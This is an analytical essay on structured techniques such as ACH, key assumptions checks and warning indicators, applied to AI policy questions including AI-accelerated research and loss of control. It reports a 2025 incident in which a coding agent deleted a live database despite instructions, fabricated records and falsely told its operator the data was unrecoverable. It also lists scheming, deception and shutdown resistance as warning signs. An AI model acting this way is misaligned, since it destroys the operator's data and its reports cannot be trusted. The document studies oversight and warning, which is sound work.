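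A defender of ACH can reply that analysts can add base rates (how often each explanation turns out to be right in similar cases) as another row of evidence, as Demski's own sample grid does. In the example, the new row would be consistent with H1 and inconsistent with H2 and H3, so H1 and H3 would tie with one inconsistency mark each. If the analyst gave a double mark for a probability as low as 0.1, H1 would win. If 0.2 also earned a double mark, H1 and H3 would tie again. So ACH can include base rates, but the result then depends on how low a probability must be to earn a double mark.

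### Experiments on confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research company 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants considered three hypotheses: that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard into the gun, that friction had ignited the powder, or that the gun captain had planted a device. The evidence came in four batches of 15, and after each batch they stated their confidence in each hypothesis. Half of the participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other half rated the evidence only at the end.

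Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a hypothesis and how strongly they rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it. Among the 12 participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts, this correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the 12 who had, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, but that difference could easily be chance. Across all 24 participants, those who used ACH were not noticeably more willing than the others to give up their first hypothesis. Each subgroup had only five to seven people, so even the drop from 0.77 to 0.19 is uncertain. Heuer designed ACH for intelligence analysts, and the drop did not appear among participants who had done that work.

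A later experiment with 191 law students found no such benefit. Students trained in ACH and students who were only told about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that might clear a suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

The layout of the matrix may be part of the trouble. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first hypothesis, while people who gave weight to the evidence against would choose the second. Participants saw the usual ACH matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses as rows, or the same information as text. Most of those given the usual matrix or the text chose the first hypothesis, which suggests confirmation bias, although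 the majority with the usual matrix was small enough to be due to chance. Most of those who saw the hypotheses as rows chose the second. Reading along a row may help because it brings together everything about one hypothesis. This is one result from one problem, but the layout is easy to change.

The researchers then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, using the standard layout. About two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. Confirmation bias may therefore be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. Nine participants counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes. When the credibility of the evidence changed, only three of these nine changed their answer, compared with 98 percent of those who weighed both sides.

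### Experiments on accuracy

Nobody has established what caused the Iowa explosion, so Cheikes and colleagues could not say who was right. Dhami and colleagues used a problem whose answer could be calculated. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to take a half-day ACH course either before or after the task. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent), how common each of 12 features was in each tribe, and which features the man had. If the features are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe.

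Of the analysts who used ACH, 36 percent chose the Conda, compared with 33 percent of the control group and the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Only 12 percent of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 52 percent of the control group. Without the shares, the smallest tribe appears slightly more likely than the others. Choosing it for that reason is the same mistake as choosing the leak in the invented AI example.

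ACH did change how people worked. Its users were more likely to list all 12 features, and 15 of the 25 checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one of the 25 people who didn't use ACH. But 19 of the ACH users added up supporting as well as opposing evidence, against their instructions, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after a short course, which may differ from how Heuer intended it to be used.

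A 2018 analysis examined the probabilities the same 50 analysts gave on a final questionnaire. The four tribes covered every possibility, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. The totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the control group. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Both differences could be due to chance. The ACH group was much better at judging which features were useful, but this didn't make its probabilities more accurate.

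Real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used evidence closer to what an intelligence report contains. They asked 227 Canadian non-analysts with university degrees whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with reliability ratings. Participants had first said what probability they attached to each phrase and rating, so Karvetski and Mandel could calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person.

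ACH users were no closer to Bayes' rule than the control group. Each case came in two versions, with the same evidence but the two answers swapped. ACH users' probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points between versions, compared with 18 in the control group. The gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave some weight to evidence that, by their own estimates, was no better than a coin flip. The background check served as the base rate and had its own row in the ACH matrix, so the defender's remedy was already in place, and it didn't give ACH an advantage. However, Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another, and had no true answers to score them against.

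### Recalibrating and averaging judgments

The 2018 analysis also included two statistical corrections, which analysts can apply after giving their probabilities. The researchers first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the nearest set that added up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent would become 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent. This correction reduced the average error across both groups from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

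Some of this improvement arises because averaging and rescaling pull extreme answers toward the middle. When the researchers applied the same corrections to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the four tribes closer to the correct one, and it did not improve the ranking when applied to random numbers. An AI policy team could copy the procedure by having three people estimate the probabilities separately before they discuss them.

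### Short tasks and long policy questions

In these experiments, people worked alone for a few hours at most, on hypotheses the researchers supplied. An AI policy team may spend months on a question, and the hardest part may be thinking of the right explanation. There is little evidence on whether ACH helps with that. Dhami and colleagues mention research on 27 junior engineers, in which ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using other techniques. Heuer also expected the matrix to help colleagues see where they disagreed. In a study of nine three-person student groups using a collaborative version of ACH, confirmation bias persisted, but the study had no comparison group without ACH.

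Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on real problems than on their simple one, because real evidence is ambiguous and sometimes deceptive. This is convincing for the counting rule, which won't become more accurate as the evidence gets worse, but less convincing for the matrix as a record. A matrix is more useful to a team with 200 documents and a change of staff halfway through than to one person with 12 facts on a sheet of paper.

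The tribe problem also included exact base rates, which AI policy analysts rarely have. In the invented example, successful training remains more probable than the leak only if the analyst initially thought it more than four times as probable. One reasonable analyst might have started at seven times and another at three. They could agree on every cell of the matrix and still reach opposite conclusions, and neither would see why unless they had written down their priors.

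## Key assumptions checks and warning indicators

Analysts usually know they have priors, even if they don't write them down, but they often don't notice their assumptions. In October 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington, D.C., spent much of their time looking for a white van, and many commentators expected a white man acting alone. The killers were two Black men in a blue Chevrolet. A key assumptions check is meant to identify such beliefs while there is still time to question them.

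### The steps of the check

The analyst works through five steps, preferably with colleagues who had no part in the original judgment.

1. Write down the judgment in a sentence or two.
2. List what must be true for it to hold, including things that seem too obvious to mention.
3. Ask why anyone believes each item, and in what circumstances it would fail.
4. Sort the items into supported, uncertain and unsupported.
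5. Turn the weak items into things to watch, and reword the judgment if it depends too heavily on them.

ICD 203 requires analysts to state the assumptions on which an argument depends, and a key assumptions check is a way of finding them. The check can easily produce a very long list. To shorten it, the analyst can suppose that an assumption is false and see whether the judgment still stands. If it does, the assumption isn't key.

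### A worked example on the pace of AI research

Whether AI will speed up AI research is a good subject for a key assumptions check, because people interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner et al., 2026) reports on an expert workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

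Suppose that in mid-October 2026 an analyst reads Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

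The claim that AI will not soon speed up AI research sharply is too vague to be proved wrong, so the analyst makes it more definite: "AI is unlikely to double the pace of progress at any leading developer before the end of 2027, compared with the pace from early 2024 to October 2025." The table shows what a check might produce, with illustrative ratings.

| What must be true | Why believe it | When it would fail | Rating in mid-October |
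|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents cannot carry out research projects alone. | They did poorly in a direct test. | An agent matches a human innovation it has never seen. | Supported |
| Faster coding does little for the overall pace, because other work takes as long as before. | AI writes most of Google's code, yet Google finds no significant acceleration. | Agents take over the design and interpretation of experiments. | Uncertain |
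| Google's measurements would reveal a speed-up. | Its index has risen steadily. | The gains come in skills that the index misses. | Uncertain |
| Other leading developers are in the same position as Google. | There is no direct evidence. | Another developer turns out to be progressing much faster. | Unsupported |
| AI's research abilities will not improve much by the end of 2027. | There is no good reason. | Results climb quickly from one model to the next. | Unsupported |

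The direct test comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to discover a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent human-authored paper they had not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one innovation, so "supported" is a fairly generous rating.

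The assumption about coding has some arithmetic behind it. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the pace rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding takes up 30 percent of research time, even instant coding would make research only about 1.4 times faster. AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace. But this calculation assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less effort to write, they may run experiments they would previously have skipped, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much that matters.

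In November, new evidence arrived on nearly every row. The assumption that other developers resembled Google changed the most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

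Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, the analyst should withdraw "unlikely". If AI accounted for, say, 70 percent of the increase, it had already raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.7 more than a year before the deadline.

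At the end of the month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the company's October report. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that he credited it with the faster pace of new releases.

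The two statements may be compatible. In The News International's account, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which it could do without speeding up the whole process much. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. And an executive talking about competitors has a reason to stress speed, while a safety report is more reassuring if it shows no speed-up. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right, but has less reason than before to trust that Google's measurements would reveal a speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they find that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

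The assumption about agents working alone held up better. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

This example shows how the check works, but not that an analyst using it in October would have found the assumption that failed. That assumption is easy to find when one already knows what happened in November.

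### Choosing what to watch

The last step is to choose warning indicators for the weak assumptions, and Sarma and colleagues suggest two. They think planners who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete multiweek software engineering projects autonomously, or if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research.

Both triggers are more concrete than "AI gets much better at research", but the 50 percent trigger doesn't specify what is being measured. AI passed 50 percent of Google's production code some time ago, but the share of code changes that need no human had reached only about 12 percent. The multiweek trigger doesn't specify how many projects the AI must complete, or how reliably. Analysts should settle these details in advance, because otherwise people can later choose whichever measure supports their existing view.

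Because developers hold most of the data, Sarma and colleagues want them to track how many experiments agents run and for how long, how often the agents make errors, and what kinds of problems researchers delegate to them. Developers could record this in a standard format now and release it later if governments and companies agree on how to share it.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on benchmarks that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. Policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. It therefore makes sense to attach a trigger to a reassessment, which takes a few days, before attaching one to a policy.

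### Indications and warning

An assumptions check looks for ways a judgment could fail, while indications and warning is a method for identifying the observable signs that would come before a feared development. American intelligence agencies developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and the movement of armies. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies it to AI. The paper draws on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations.

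They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An indicator is a behavior that could signal movement toward that state, and an indication is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. The distinction is useful because people can use the list of indicators to know what to look for before anything has happened.

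Three of the seven indicators concern dishonesty toward people: scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), deception and manipulation. Two others are resisting shutdown or correction and acquiring resources without permission. The last two are goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere, and the gradual loss of good behavior after release.

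Some of these behaviors are much easier to observe than others. A company can detect unauthorized resource acquisition through unexpected network connections, strange permission requests or unusual calls to other software. For scheming, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for missing or inconsistent steps in a model's written reasoning, and for deception they suggest comparing its answers in tests and in real use. These signs are weaker, since a model's written reasoning may be incomplete for reasons unrelated to scheming. The report's working group wants continuous monitoring after release because it doubts that one-time tests will be enough for future systems.

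The indications inform a warning level on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviors, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3, incidents form a pattern, and at Level 4 they are widespread and cause measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

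The current level is hard to determine because two careful people could apply the scale to the same event and rate it two levels apart. In one of the report's cases, from 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data was unrecoverable. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and two in the same system can be enough for Level 3. The description of Level 4 includes three indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm, so the incident could also be rated Level 4.

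It is also unclear who should act. The report addresses AI companies, safety researchers and policymakers, and urges them to agree on their responses before a crisis. However, the scale does not specify who declares a level or what anyone must do at each one, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete countermeasures to later publications. By contrast, a military warning officer reports to a commander who has forces and a plan. An equivalent for AI might require the developer to restrict a model's permissions at Level 3 and notify a named government office within a day.

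Warnings from the scale may also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. They also expect that loss of control could happen in unforeseen ways, which no list of indicators can cover.

### The false-alarm problem

The report argues that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. This is a statement about what should worry decision-makers, not an estimate of the risk, but 5 percent makes a convenient starting point for a calculation. Suppose that 5 percent of AI systems are heading toward a loss of control. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of these systems and in 20 percent of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system showing the sign is dangerous is

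$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.045}{0.235} \approx 0.19$$

If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 45 of those and in 190 of the 950 harmless ones, then only 45 of the 235 alarms are real, or about 19 percent. Many people would guess a figure near 90 percent, because the sign appears in most dangerous systems and they forget how many harmless ones there are.

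The probability would rise from 19 to about 49 percent if only 5 percent of harmless systems showed the sign. Adding a second sign with the original error rates would instead raise it to about 52 percent, but only if the two signs were independent, and the seven indicators overlap. For example, a model that schemes will usually also deceive.

If the sign were absent, the probability would fall from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent. But some dangerous systems would hide the evidence. If concealment reduced the chance of seeing the sign in a dangerous system from 90 to 50 percent, its absence would lower the probability only to about 3 percent.

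The real error rates are unknown. Researchers could estimate how often ordinary systems show a sign by looking at many of them, but they have no confirmed losses of control from which to estimate the 90 percent. Some of the report's examples suggest that false alarms would be common. In one, about 12 percent of AI-generated code files contained security vulnerabilities, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat as goal misgeneralization. Human programmers write vulnerable code too, and most of it has nothing to do with a loss of control.

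A 19 percent probability may still be enough to justify reading a system's logs or cutting off its network access, though probably not shutting down a service that millions of people use. A false alarm can also make people take the next warning less seriously. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. That October, its intelligence chiefs thought the preparations for a real attack were an exercise.

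### Evidence on structured techniques in general

There is little research on structured techniques as a class, and some of it is critical. A RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that intelligence agencies were increasingly using these techniques without systematically evaluating them. In a pilot review, publications that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. This would be useful to a policymaker who has to prepare for several futures. But the techniques were not assigned at random, so the difference could be due to the analysts or the topics. A publication can also cover more outcomes without being more accurate about any of them.

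Coulthart (2017), in *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques*, looked for research on each technique and found the evidence uneven. Outside intelligence analysis, psychologists have found that people usually produce more ideas when they think separately and then combine their lists than when they brainstorm aloud together. People doing an assumptions check could therefore write their own lists before they meet, although the experiments were about ideas in general, not hidden assumptions.

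Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the techniques spread because respected insiders found them sensible, not because anyone had tested them. A remedy for bias can also overcorrect. Earlier research by Mandel and others found that more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious overall. If analysts already lack confidence, a technique that mainly gives them reasons for doubt could make their forecasts worse.

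This objection applies to the key assumptions check because in every step the analyst looks for ways the judgment could be wrong, but never checks whether they have hedged too much. An easy fix would be for the analyst to also ask what evidence would justify more confidence, but the revised check has been tested no more than the original.

Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) add in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that breaking a problem into parts may introduce error, because small inconsistencies in how analysts judge each part can add up. Suppose a judgment depends on five independent assumptions. An analyst who thinks each is 95 percent likely to be true should conclude that there is a 77 percent chance that all five are. A colleague who says 90 percent for each gets 59 percent. A five-point difference on each assumption has become an 18-point difference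 overall. The check is therefore safer for finding weak points than for calculating a probability.

According to a 2023 defense of the techniques, they contribute to insight and transparency, so they should not be judged on accuracy alone. The claim about transparency is easier to accept, because a colleague can challenge a listed assumption much more easily than an unstated one. The claim about insight needs evidence. Researchers could compare how many important assumptions people find with and without a key assumptions check, and test whether knowing about them changes any decisions.

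No controlled study appears to have tested the key assumptions check by itself. In the closest experiment, by Dhami and colleagues, ACH users checked their assumptions far more often than the control group but were hardly more accurate. This is weak evidence about assumptions checks, because the ACH users also neglected the base rates and the problem gave them all the facts they needed. An assumptions check should help most when important facts are missing, and nobody seems to have tested it under those conditions.
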